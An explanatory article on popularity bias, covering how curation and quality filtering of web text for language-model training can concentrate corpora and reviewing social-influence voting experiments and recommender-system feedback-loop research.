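# Popularity bias in curated training data and its effect on what models learn

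## What is popularity bias in training data?

Popularity bias is the tendency of a system to favour items that are already popular by more than their quality or relevance warrants. The term comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products to a website's users. Definitions vary among the 123 papers that Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*. Some count any emphasis on popular items as a bias, others count only an emphasis larger than the items' popularity would justify, and a few apply the term to lopsided data itself. A narrow definition suits training data better. Well-known sources are sometimes well known because they are good, and a broad definition would label every preference for them a bias without considering whether their quality justifies it.

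A large language model learns from a training corpus, which its developers select from a larger body of text. People can't read it all, so developers rely on signals that a computer can calculate. Some of these signals partly reflect how much attention a source has already received, so the corpus may favor sources that were already prominent, and the model may favor them too.

### From the web to the model

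Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that has copied public web pages into an open archive since 2008. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put the archive at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added every month. Much of it is spam, broken text or repetition. Curation means choosing which of these documents go into the corpus, and in what proportions.

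*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the steps in detail. The team began with 252.6 billion documents and used a program to extract the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed pages from spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two-thirds of these were exact copies of other documents. After the team removed those copies, then near-copies, and then repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained.

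A quality filter is a rule or trained classifier that scores documents so that developers can discard those below some threshold. Only after the earlier steps did the Olmo team score every document this way. They used a second classifier to sort the documents into 24 topics, then split each topic into 20 quality tiers, which produced 480 bins.

The last step before training was mixing, which sets how much of each bin the model is trained on. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula to predict which mixture would score best on a set of tests, and drew documents accordingly. The chosen mixture held far more science and software text than the web does, which illustrates how the choice of tests also shapes a corpus. The web portion shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion (a token is a word or a piece of one). Academic papers, computer code, mathematics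 and encyclopedias brought the total to 5.93 trillion. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict each next token in this mixture.

Mixing can raise a document's weight as well as lower it. In one example from *Olmo 3*, mixing drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. A famous source can still make up very little of the data by volume. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the final mix.

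*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes deeper cuts to English web text, from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, keeping about one token in fifteen. Removing near-duplicates took out 53%, simple rules took out 68% of the remainder, and a trained classifier took out 55% of what was left.

Albalak and colleagues divide all such steps into two parts, a utility function that scores each document and a selection mechanism that uses the score to decide whether to include it. For example, a developer might score each page by how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article and keep only pages that score above 0.9. Popularity affects the score, but how far it skews the corpus also depends on the cut-off.

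### Direct and indirect signals

A popularity signal is a count of what people did with an item, such as votes on a forum post, stars on a code repository, or the links between websites that Common Crawl uses to decide which sites to visit. A developer who selects training data by such a count is using popularity directly.

The number of copies a page has on the web is a less obvious sign of popularity. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on another open model, notes that a well-regarded article may appear on many sites because people repost it. But templates and boilerplate also appear millions of times, and repeated crawls of one page produce copies too. *K2-V2* (2025), on a later model in the same line, describes repeating documents in training according to their copy counts, though it calls duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". Its method follows an earlier scheme, described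 in *FineWeb2* (2025), that includes a document with two to five copies three times and one with more than a thousand copies ten times.

*FineWeb2*, which describes a multilingual web corpus, found that the most heavily copied documents were generally of lower quality and should be repeated less. *K2-V2* itself notes that clusters of a thousand or more near-copies usually contain text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. The Olmo team considered copy counts a weak sign of quality but discarded them to control repetition by other means. The disagreement is partly about which range of copy counts is being considered. A handful of copies may well mean that people found a page worth reposting, while a page with ten thousand copies is usually legal boilerplate.

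A quality filter can introduce popularity bias without measuring popularity directly. Developers commonly train a classifier to distinguish a reference corpus of texts they consider good from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that resemble the reference. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the references used for several well-known models. OpenAI's GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Meta's LLaMA used the pages that Wikipedia cites. An unknown author's page can pass such a filter if it reads like an encyclopedia, but an equally informative page written like a village newsletter may fail. Longpre and colleagues note that "quality" in their experiments refers only to the classifier's output, a caution that applies to most uses of the word in this field.

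### Three links and a loop

The claim under examination is a chain:

1. The signal measures popularity as well as quality.
2. Selecting by the signal concentrates the corpus, so that a few sources supply more of it than before.
3. The model reproduces that concentration in its outputs.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

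Reflection's researchers tested two widely used open quality classifiers on a small set of web pages that people had labelled good or bad. The classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance. The researchers had picked the pages to expose particular failures, so the scores probably understate ordinary performance. The result shows that the classifiers track something other than readers' judgement, but not that they track fame.

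A signal can also be heavily influenced by fame and still have little effect on the corpus, if the threshold is so low that nearly everything passes or if the mixing step restores the balance. And a concentrated corpus need not produce a concentrated model, since a model might learn enough from rare documents to represent them well. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence on this last point. It found that models' judgements of something's popularity follow its frequency in the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia-based measures.

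A feedback loop can also form when model outputs enter the corpora that train later models. AI-generated text is already on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, report 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Both studies used the same detection program on samples from Common Crawl, but only Visokay and colleagues corrected for the program's errors and reweighted their sample to match the archive. Their estimate for English-language pages is 32.8%, more than three times the Pew figure, so the exact level is uncertain.

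Visokay and colleagues rank websites by centrality, a measure of how prominent a site is in the network of links between sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier and 27.5% in the least central. A developer who prefers heavily linked sites will therefore, for now, take in less machine-written text, so popularity bias can counteract the feedback loop.

Language models can influence later models' training data even when humans wrote all of it, because a model's labels can affect which writers are included. Reflection trained its quality classifier on labels from a language model. So did the Meituan researchers Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *CuraWeb*, using GPT-4o to label 500,000 documents.

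### How to measure concentration

Concentration is the share of a corpus that comes from a few sources. The simplest measure is the share held by the top 1% of sources. In Visokay and colleagues' figures for August 2026, the 1% of web domains with the highest centrality held about 29% of pages. Because centrality is based on links rather than size, the largest 1% of domains must hold at least that share.

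The other 99% of domains form the long tail, the many sources that each appear rarely. Examples in the study include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 18,500 domain names with more than a thousand documents each in one slice of Common Crawl, and 14.7 million with fewer. The two groups also contain different kinds of sites. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that news, forums, social media and encyclopedias make up 72.9% of the most heavily represented domains, while personal and organisational sites, blogs and shops make up 97% of a random sample.

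The Gini coefficient summarises the whole distribution in one number. Economists use it for incomes, where national values of 0.3 to 0.4 are typical. With n sources sorted from smallest to largest, and x₁ to xₙ as their sizes, it is

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)) − (n + 1)/n

A value of 0 means all sources are the same size, and a value near 1 means one source holds almost everything. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, applied this measure to the PDF files in one Common Crawl snapshot, treating each file as a source, and got 0.807. Half of the text was in 3% of the files that contained any.

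How concentrated a corpus appears can depend on whether you count documents or tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, one host supplies 9.3% of the tokens in the web-page portion but only 0.09% of the documents, and 37 hosts supply half of the tokens. The choice of which sources to mix can also concentrate a corpus more than filtering does. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most common domain in C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl, makes up less than 0.05% of it, while arxiv.org accounts for over 12% of the documents in RedPajama, whose makers deliberately added scientific papers.

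### The arithmetic of filtering

A filter's effect on concentration depends on keep rates. The keep rate is the fraction of a source's documents that the filter lets through. A source's new share is proportional to its old share times its keep rate:

new share = (old share × keep rate) / (the sum of old share × keep rate over all sources)

In a hypothetical web of 20,000 pages, half the pages belong to 10 large sites with 1,000 pages each, and half belong to 1,000 small sites with 10 pages each. A filter keeps 30% of the large sites' pages and 10% of the small sites' pages.

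| | Pages from the large sites | Pages from the small sites | Large sites' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| After one pass | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
| After a second pass at the same rates | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Each filtering pass multiplies the odds in favour of the large sites by the ratio of the keep rates. That ratio is three to one here, so two passes take the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. The bias compounds only if the second filter is different but has a similar bias towards large sites, because running an identical filter again would change nothing. Pipelines do stack filters, and Li and colleagues complain that existing pipelines use the same quality score in several stages, so the same bias builds up from one stage to the next.

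The Gini coefficient of the invented web starts at 0.49 and rises to 0.74 after the first pass if every small site keeps exactly one page. After the second pass, only 100 small-site pages remain, so at least 900 of the 1,000 small sites have none. If those 100 pages all come from different sites, the coefficient is 0.98 when the missing sites count as zeros. It is 0.81 when they are left out, as they would be in a statistic calculated from the finished corpus alone.

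A filter that keeps a fraction K of all documents can multiply a source's share by at most 1/K, which happens when it keeps all of that source's documents. Li and colleagues report that, on the same 39.1 billion documents, the usual fixed rules would have kept 32.6% and their own looser rules kept 87.3%. A source's share could therefore grow up to about threefold under the fixed rules and by up to about 15% under the looser ones.

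Unequal keep rates can be unrelated to fame. Reflection's team ran a standard set of filtering rules over the science, code and mathematics pages in its finished corpus and found that the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens. A rule that penalises symbols misclassifies formulas and program code as garbage.

Whether concentration is harmful depends on what the filter removes. If the 1,000 small sites in the example are spam and the ten large ones are universities and newspapers, the large sites' share still rises from 50% to 75% to 90%, but almost anyone would call the result a better corpus. If the small sites instead belong to local clubs and rabbit breeders, the shares change in the same way, but the corpus loses much of what those people know about rabbits. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier-based filters work by cutting out the worst text, and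 that the text they keep does not much resemble the reference corpus. If that holds widely, a good part of the concentration that filters cause may be a by-product of cleaning. Filtering is biased toward popular sites when the gap in keep rates is wider than the gap in quality, and detecting this takes a measure of quality that is not itself based on popularity.

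## Do votes and download counts measure quality?

Vote counts on most websites are an imperfect measure of quality because voters don't see every item or judge each one independently. People see the current count before they add to it, and the site tends to show them items whose counts are already high. Part of any count therefore reflects earlier counts, and a developer who selects text by votes or downloads needs to know roughly how large that part is.

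### Cumulative advantage

Cumulative advantage is the process by which early success, earned or accidental, brings further success. The sociologist Robert Merton described it among scientists in 1968, observing that a famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for much the same work. He called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel that promises more to those who already have. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to citations in a model in which new papers are more likely to cite papers that already have more citations. The model produces a few papers with very many citations and many with hardly any, even if all the papers are equally good.

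The Pólya urn is the simplest model of downloads attracting more downloads. Two identical songs start with one download each, and each new download goes to a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first new download is equally likely to go to either song. If song A gets it, A has two of the three downloads and gets the next one with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both new downloads is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one each.

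The pattern holds however long the process runs. Any particular order in which A gets k of n new downloads has probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. A split of 99 to 1 is as likely as an even one.

If people chose between the songs by tossing fair coins, each song's share of a thousand downloads would be within about three percentage points of 50% in nineteen runs out of twenty. In the urn, one song ends up with more than 90% of the downloads in one run out of five. The shares also settle early. After the first hundred downloads they usually drift by no more than about five points, so anyone watching a single run sees a stable winner and no sign that the songs were identical. Adding one fake download to A before the process begins is enough to make A finish ahead in three runs out of four.

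In the urn model, newcomers have no taste of their own, which is obviously too strong an assumption. It is hard to tell how far off it is from ordinary sales data, because they record only one run of history. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagine trying to convince a Harry Potter fan that the first book could have flopped. Eight publishers had turned it down, but the fan can always reply that it was what readers wanted. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times to see whether the same book won.

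### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran two successive experiments on Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, mostly American teenagers and young adults. The researchers sampled the bands from about a thousand that paid for pages on a music-hosting site, and dropped any that toured widely or drew many visitors. A college radio DJ and the music editor of a teen website recognised none of the remaining bands.

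A visitor picked a song from a menu, listened, rated it from one to five stars, and then chose whether to download it. The site sent a fifth of visitors to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors saw only their own world's counts, so a song's popularity developed separately in each world.

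Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its fraction of all downloads in a world, and its quality by its market share in the independent condition. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the 48 market shares. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all songs. Because any two groups differ a little by chance, they also calculated a baseline by splitting the independent group in half at random a thousand times and comparing the halves.

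"Quality" here means how much a song appeals to this audience when listeners can't see one another's choices. Teenagers' downloads don't measure musical merit. Most of the studies below define quality in a similar way, so they can show whether popularity reflects what people would have chosen on their own, but not whether a popular article is accurate or useful for training a model.

One experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, with the download counts beside them. The other showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Under both layouts, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the worlds differed from one another by more than the random halves did. Both effects were larger with the ranked list.

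The comparison between layouts is the weaker part of the design because the experiments ran one after the other and the proportion of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and Watts later repeated the ranked-list version with 2,930 people from a quite different pool and got similar results, so the change in recruits probably matters little.

A ranked list influences people both by displaying the counts and by putting the leaders where people look first. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) cites a reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues in which the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Much of the effect was therefore on attention, and the typical visitor listened to only one of the 48 songs.

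Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks, while the best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song might become a modest hit in one of the experiment's worlds and a runaway hit in another. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

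Salganik and Watts then tested what happens when the counts are false. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants, they let downloads build up for a while and then inverted the chart in two worlds, so that the least popular song took the count and position of the most popular, the second least popular took those of the second most popular, and so on. After that, new downloads were counted accurately. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but overall the inversion weakened the correlation between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded less music.

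### One fake vote

Music Lab was an artificial market that tracked downloads rather than votes. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) studied the same question on a working news site, unnamed for legal reasons, where users vote on one another's comments. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers gave some comments a fake upvote at the start, gave others a fake downvote, and left the rest alone.

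The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to rate it positively, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. The herding appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" section. The sociologist Duncan Watts, one of the designers of Music Lab, wondered whether the effect depended on this site's users being generous in general.

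Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people added their own downvotes while others defended the comment, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor also describes an attempt to find out whether fake upvotes worked by drawing in a friendlier crowd or by changing the opinions of the same crowd. The data gave little support to the first explanation, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their minds.

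The site listed comments by recency, so a vote did not move a comment up the page. The 25% therefore comes mostly from people reacting to the score they saw. On Reddit, votes also affect position, because the site ranks posts by score. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger ran a program there from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes it picked a new post and, at random, upvoted it, downvoted it or did nothing. It cast some votes at once and others after a delay of up to an hour. It recorded each post's score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups. The trial covered 93,019 posts. A parallel trial did the same for comments, but the paper gives their number as 128,316 in its introduction and 96,486 in its table of sample sizes.

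One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. One downvote lowered the average final score by 5%. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect on the average, while a downvote cut the final score by 37%.

These averages need some care because a small number of very high scores dominate them. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the posts alone, found that half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less. An added downvote lowered the median from 2 to 1, but an added upvote left it unchanged. The upvote mattered for the minority of posts that had a chance of becoming popular, not for the typical post.

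The most likely reason downvotes did lasting harm on Reddit but not on the other site is comment placement. When the newest comments come first, a downvoted comment stays visible and sympathetic readers can vote it back up. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread a single downvote may push a comment out of sight, where readers can't correct its score. Glenski and Weninger suspect this too, though they didn't record each comment's position on the page.

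Stoddard found cleaner evidence of how placement affects scores on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and upvote links. An article enters the site's main ranking once its score passes a minimum. Stoddard compared only articles that entered with exactly three votes within half an hour of submission. Whether such an article landed on the first or second page depended on what else was in the ranking at that moment, which is close to luck. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

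### Do inflated scores correct themselves?

All of this shows that popularity leads to more popularity, but it doesn't show that the wrong item wins. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt has made the best case that the wrong item usually doesn't win, and he begins by asking how strong the feedback is.

Suppose that 90% of people so far have chosen the worse of two options. If at least 90% of the next group also choose it, the error persists. If only 60% do, its share falls and the next group sees a smaller majority, so the error shrinks. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) states that the error persists only if the probability of choosing the inferior option is at least as high as its share of past choices. In the Pólya urn model the two are always equal, so the worse option's lead doesn't tend to shrink.

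Real people follow the crowd less closely than the urn model assumes. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose the inferior option on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers pick it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share drops to 75%. The next group then chooses it 45% of the time, and the overall share keeps falling.

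The gap between an item's share of the votes and the share it would get from independent voters shrinks more slowly when people give more weight to the crowd. If they give weight w to the crowd and 1 − w to their own taste, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−(1 − w), where N is the number of votes cast so far. At w = 0.5, the gap halves each time N quadruples. At w = 0.9, N has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap, and at w = 1 the gap never closes. Self-correction can therefore take many votes, and most posts get only a handful before they disappear from view.

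Van de Rijt reexamined six earlier studies and found that in each, people's response to others' choices was too weak to keep an inferior option on top. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. People gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when the group was unanimous, but only 9% of the time when one person in the group gave the right answer.

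The Music Lab data also look better when reanalyzed. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the songs' ranking in each half matched their quality ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. The benchmark is the match that a group of the same size would reach by choosing independently. The figures are averages over the eight worlds.

| Layout | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark, later half |
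|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

By the end, the worlds that used the grid nearly matched independent choice. Those that used the ranked list had closed about half the distance, and one had moved further away. Van de Rijt describes both as close to completion, which seems generous for the ranked list. Most websites that collect votes use ranked lists.

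The results from the upside-down chart can also be read in two ways. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap had put the worse song ahead, and Van de Rijt found that the better song gained on it in all 20. In the most extreme pair, the best-ranked song had been moved to the bottom of the list. Among later visitors, it recovered clearly in one world, with 99 downloads to its rival's 58, but practically tied in the other, 75 to 74. These gains don't contradict the finding that most false popularity became real, because a weak song can still finish with far more downloads than it would have earned without the swap.

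The older experiments all ended before their results settled, so van de Rijt ran a new one. In it, 5,068 people answered seven questions with two options each, on topics such as wallpaper, music and which of two film stars would make the better president. Among those who saw no vote counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Another group saw counts that van de Rijt had rigged to give that option about 93% of the votes. The first hundred people in this group chose it about half the time. Its lead disappeared as real votes came in, and the better-liked option ended up ahead on all seven questions.

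This is strong evidence about people who see both options and have to pick one, but voters on a website see whatever the ranking shows them. Van de Rijt tested that situation by showing a smaller group only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the program recorded that choice automatically. On two of the seven questions, the group locked in on the inferior option, with 54% and 55% choosing it, compared with 40% and 31% of people who chose freely. So errors can become permanent when exposure follows popularity, though the other five questions came out right even under this harsh rule.

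Field experiments suggest that the first bit of success matters most. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave unearned successes to people and projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, the petition site Change.org and Wikipedia (Healy 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). Kickstarter projects that received four donations from the researchers later attracted about eight times as many donations as projects that received none. They attracted only 1.9 times as many as projects that received one, a difference that could be due to chance, and no more of them reached their funding goals. On Epinions, reviews that started with four positive ratings did slightly worse than reviews that started with one. Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* reports that, overall, early success helped but a larger amount didn't help more.

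That study found no significant effect for petitions. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again with 400 petitions and found that the more signatures they supplied, the more people signed. The effect was small, and *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior* concludes that popularity counts may play only a minor part in whether petitions succeed.

Stoddard's main result also supports votes as a measure of quality. Because nobody can rerun Reddit with the scores hidden, Stoddard estimated what each article would have scored if the same number of people had seen each one. He recorded votes every ten minutes and fitted a model in which an article's rate of voting depends on its position on the page, its age, its current score and its fixed underlying quality. When applied to the eight Music Lab worlds, the model predicted downloads under random ordering well, apart from a constant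 factor.

The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News, between 0.54 and 0.75 in five large Reddit communities, and 0.57 for Music Lab. Mediocre articles seldom reached the very top. But the method needs votes, so these correlations leave out articles that people ignored. About 5,000 articles were posted on Hacker News during the two weeks of the study, and only 1,500 of them ever reached the main ranking.

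### What a vote threshold can detect

An item with many votes probably isn't terrible, so a vote threshold, such as the three votes that OpenAI required of Reddit links when it built WebText, is somewhat useful. In the Music Lab experiment, where separate groups of listeners saw their own group's download counts, bad songs rarely did well in any group. Few mediocre articles rose to the top on Reddit or Hacker News.

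Some items below the threshold are bad and others never found readers, and the count doesn't distinguish them. Stoddard cites a study by Eric Gilbert in which more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been posted before and ignored. A low threshold is also easy to cross by accident. Half of the posts in the Reddit trial finished at 2 or less, so one friend's vote would bring many of them up to a threshold of three.

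Luck of this kind makes a corpus noisier without tilting it towards famous sources. Music Lab provides little information about that tilt, because all its bands were unknown and all its counts began at zero. On a real site, well-known items get more chances. Stoddard found that YouTube videos shared on Reddit in 2012 were posted 1.5 times on average, and those with over a million views 3.6 times. Among videos that eventually did well on Reddit, 59% of the big ones did so on the first attempt, compared with 76% of the smaller ones. People were less likely to repost a smaller video that had failed once, so part of the crowd's apparent preference for famous videos comes from repeated posting.

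Above the threshold, very large differences in score probably reflect differences in quality, at least on sites where most voters have seen the items, but moderate ones are weak evidence. The two groups of Hacker News articles that all started with three votes ended up with medians of 35 and 5, mostly because they happened to start on different pages.

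## How do recommender systems make popular items more popular?

A recommender system learns what people like from their clicks, but people can click only on what the system shows them. If it shows popular items more often, those items collect more clicks, and the system learns to show them even more often each time developers retrain it. The ranked list in the Music Lab experiment did something similar using a download count instead of a trained model.

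Researchers disagree more about how strong this loop is than about whether it exists. In most simulations, it concentrates attention on a few items, but in a field experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, concentration fell as the recommender improved.

### How being shown gets mistaken for being liked

Suppose a streaming site shows film A to 900 visitors and film B to 100 others. 8% of the visitors who see A click on it, compared with 12% for B. Visitors like B more, but the site records 72 clicks for A and only 12 for B. A model trained on those clicks alone will score A six times as high as B.

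Whether A keeps its lead depends on how the site uses the scores. If the higher-scoring film gets the prominent slot, which always reaches 900 visitors, A keeps the slot indefinitely. If the site instead divides showings in proportion to the latest clicks, A's share falls from 90% to 86%, then to 80%, and after six updates B has the majority. A's early lead becomes permanent only when a lead in clicks, however small, brings a large lead in showings. Real sites often work that way because a screen has room for only a few items.

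Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term algorithmic confounding for the way click records mix what users wanted with what the system showed them. Testing a new system on old clicks doesn't reveal the problem, because the test clicks have the same flaw. A system that makes the same choices as its predecessor looks accurate, while one that recommends good films nobody saw looks wrong. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, likewise argues that amplification becomes visible only in live or simulated use.

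### What simulated users do

Reviews tend to treat popularity amplification as settled. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes popular items becoming "increasingly dominant" as the feedback loop continues, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) says the same, citing simulations. Few researchers can experiment on a live platform, so much of the evidence comes from simulations, whose results depend on how the simulated users behave.

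Chaney and colleagues gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and compared six recommenders. One showed everybody the most consumed items, another (content filtering) matched the attributes of items to each user, and a third (matrix factorisation) inferred tastes from patterns in past choices. In each round, every user chose one item and ten new items arrived. Users favoured the top of the list, so they chose the tenth item over the first only if it was about six times as appealing.

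The researchers then compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. Some overlap is desirable, since similar people like similar things. When the researchers trained each recommender only once, after 50 rounds, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained it every round, overlap rose past the ideal and kept growing, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value generally made choices closer to their nearest neighbour's.

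The effects also depended on the type of recommender. Of the four practical methods, the popularity list made the whole population most alike and content filtering made it least alike. Content filtering and matrix factorisation made similar users more alike by about the same amount, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unevenly spread across items.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films on the site MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, three algorithms recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the researchers added the accepted films to the data and retrained the algorithms. Under all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average. The recommendations also covered less of the catalogue, especially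 under the algorithm with the steepest rise in popularity. Women supplied a quarter of the ratings, and the system's record of their tastes drifted furthest from its starting point, towards the mix of genres that the mostly male population had started with.

The simulation's design makes that result hard to avoid. A simulated user's chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list, so users could not reject a film because of their own taste. The paper's algebraic argument also assumes that recommended films are always more popular than the films in the data, which is most of what the argument is meant to prove.

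Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a different loop, in which the recommender changes the user's interests. They simulated one person who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each time an item was shown, the person's interest in it changed slightly, depending on whether they clicked. Four of the five recommenders each quickly narrowed the display and the person's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth showed items at random, and interests still drifted to extremes, but much more slowly. Because the simulation covered only one person, it doesn't show that the same few items become the most popular across a population.

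### When the loop spreads attention instead

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) gives customers tastes of their own. In its simplest model there are two products, and without a recommender customers buy the first with probability 0.7. The recommender always promotes whichever product has sold more, and customers follow its recommendation half the time. The first product's share settles at 85% with probability 0.73 or at 35% with probability 0.27, so the product most customers prefer sometimes ends up selling less than the other.

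The result differs from the self-correction that van de Rijt found when people saw vote counts. If customers gave half their weight to the products' actual shares of past sales, the first product's share would drift back to 70%. The recommender prevents this by recommending only the leading product, even when its lead is tiny.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products with working recommendation algorithms. A standard collaborative filter, which recommends what similar customers bought, raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81. The average customer heard of more products but bought fewer different ones, 1.47 instead of 1.67. A version that gave lower scores to products popular with everyone raised the Gini coefficient only to 0.74, and customers bought 1.83 different products on average. With this version, each person's purchases became more varied while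 the market became more concentrated, because the recommender often led different people to the same new products.

The comparison also depends on what the recommender replaces. A list of the five best sellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so a shop that swaps its best-seller list for a collaborative filter may end up with more varied sales.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recommenders on purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm, retraining them monthly for two simulated years. The study varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. On the Last.fm data, changes were mild, and one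 simple method sent listeners towards obscure artists.

The same study found that individual variety shrank over time at every rate of recommender adoption tested, including zero. Simulated users who ignored the recommender still drew 80% of their candidate items from things already popular with everyone or already familiar to them, so their own choices caused at least part of the narrowing.

Some reliance on popularity can improve the quality of what users pick. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) models a market whose items have a hidden quality between 0 and 1. Users sometimes pick by popularity rank and otherwise pick in proportion to quality. With no popularity bias, the average quality of the picks is about 0.67. If users follow popularity alone, it is 0.5, no better than choosing at random. The average was highest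 when users followed popularity about 40% of the time and looked some way down the ranking. When they concentrated on the top few items, chance early picks fixed the ranking.

Popularity helps in this model because individual judgement is crude. An item of quality 1 attracts only twice as many independent picks as an item of quality 0.5, and following the crowd widens that gap. Following the crowd helps only while enough people still choose independently. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, found a similar split in a related model, where popularity ranking seriously impedes quality in one regime and aligns with it perfectly in another.

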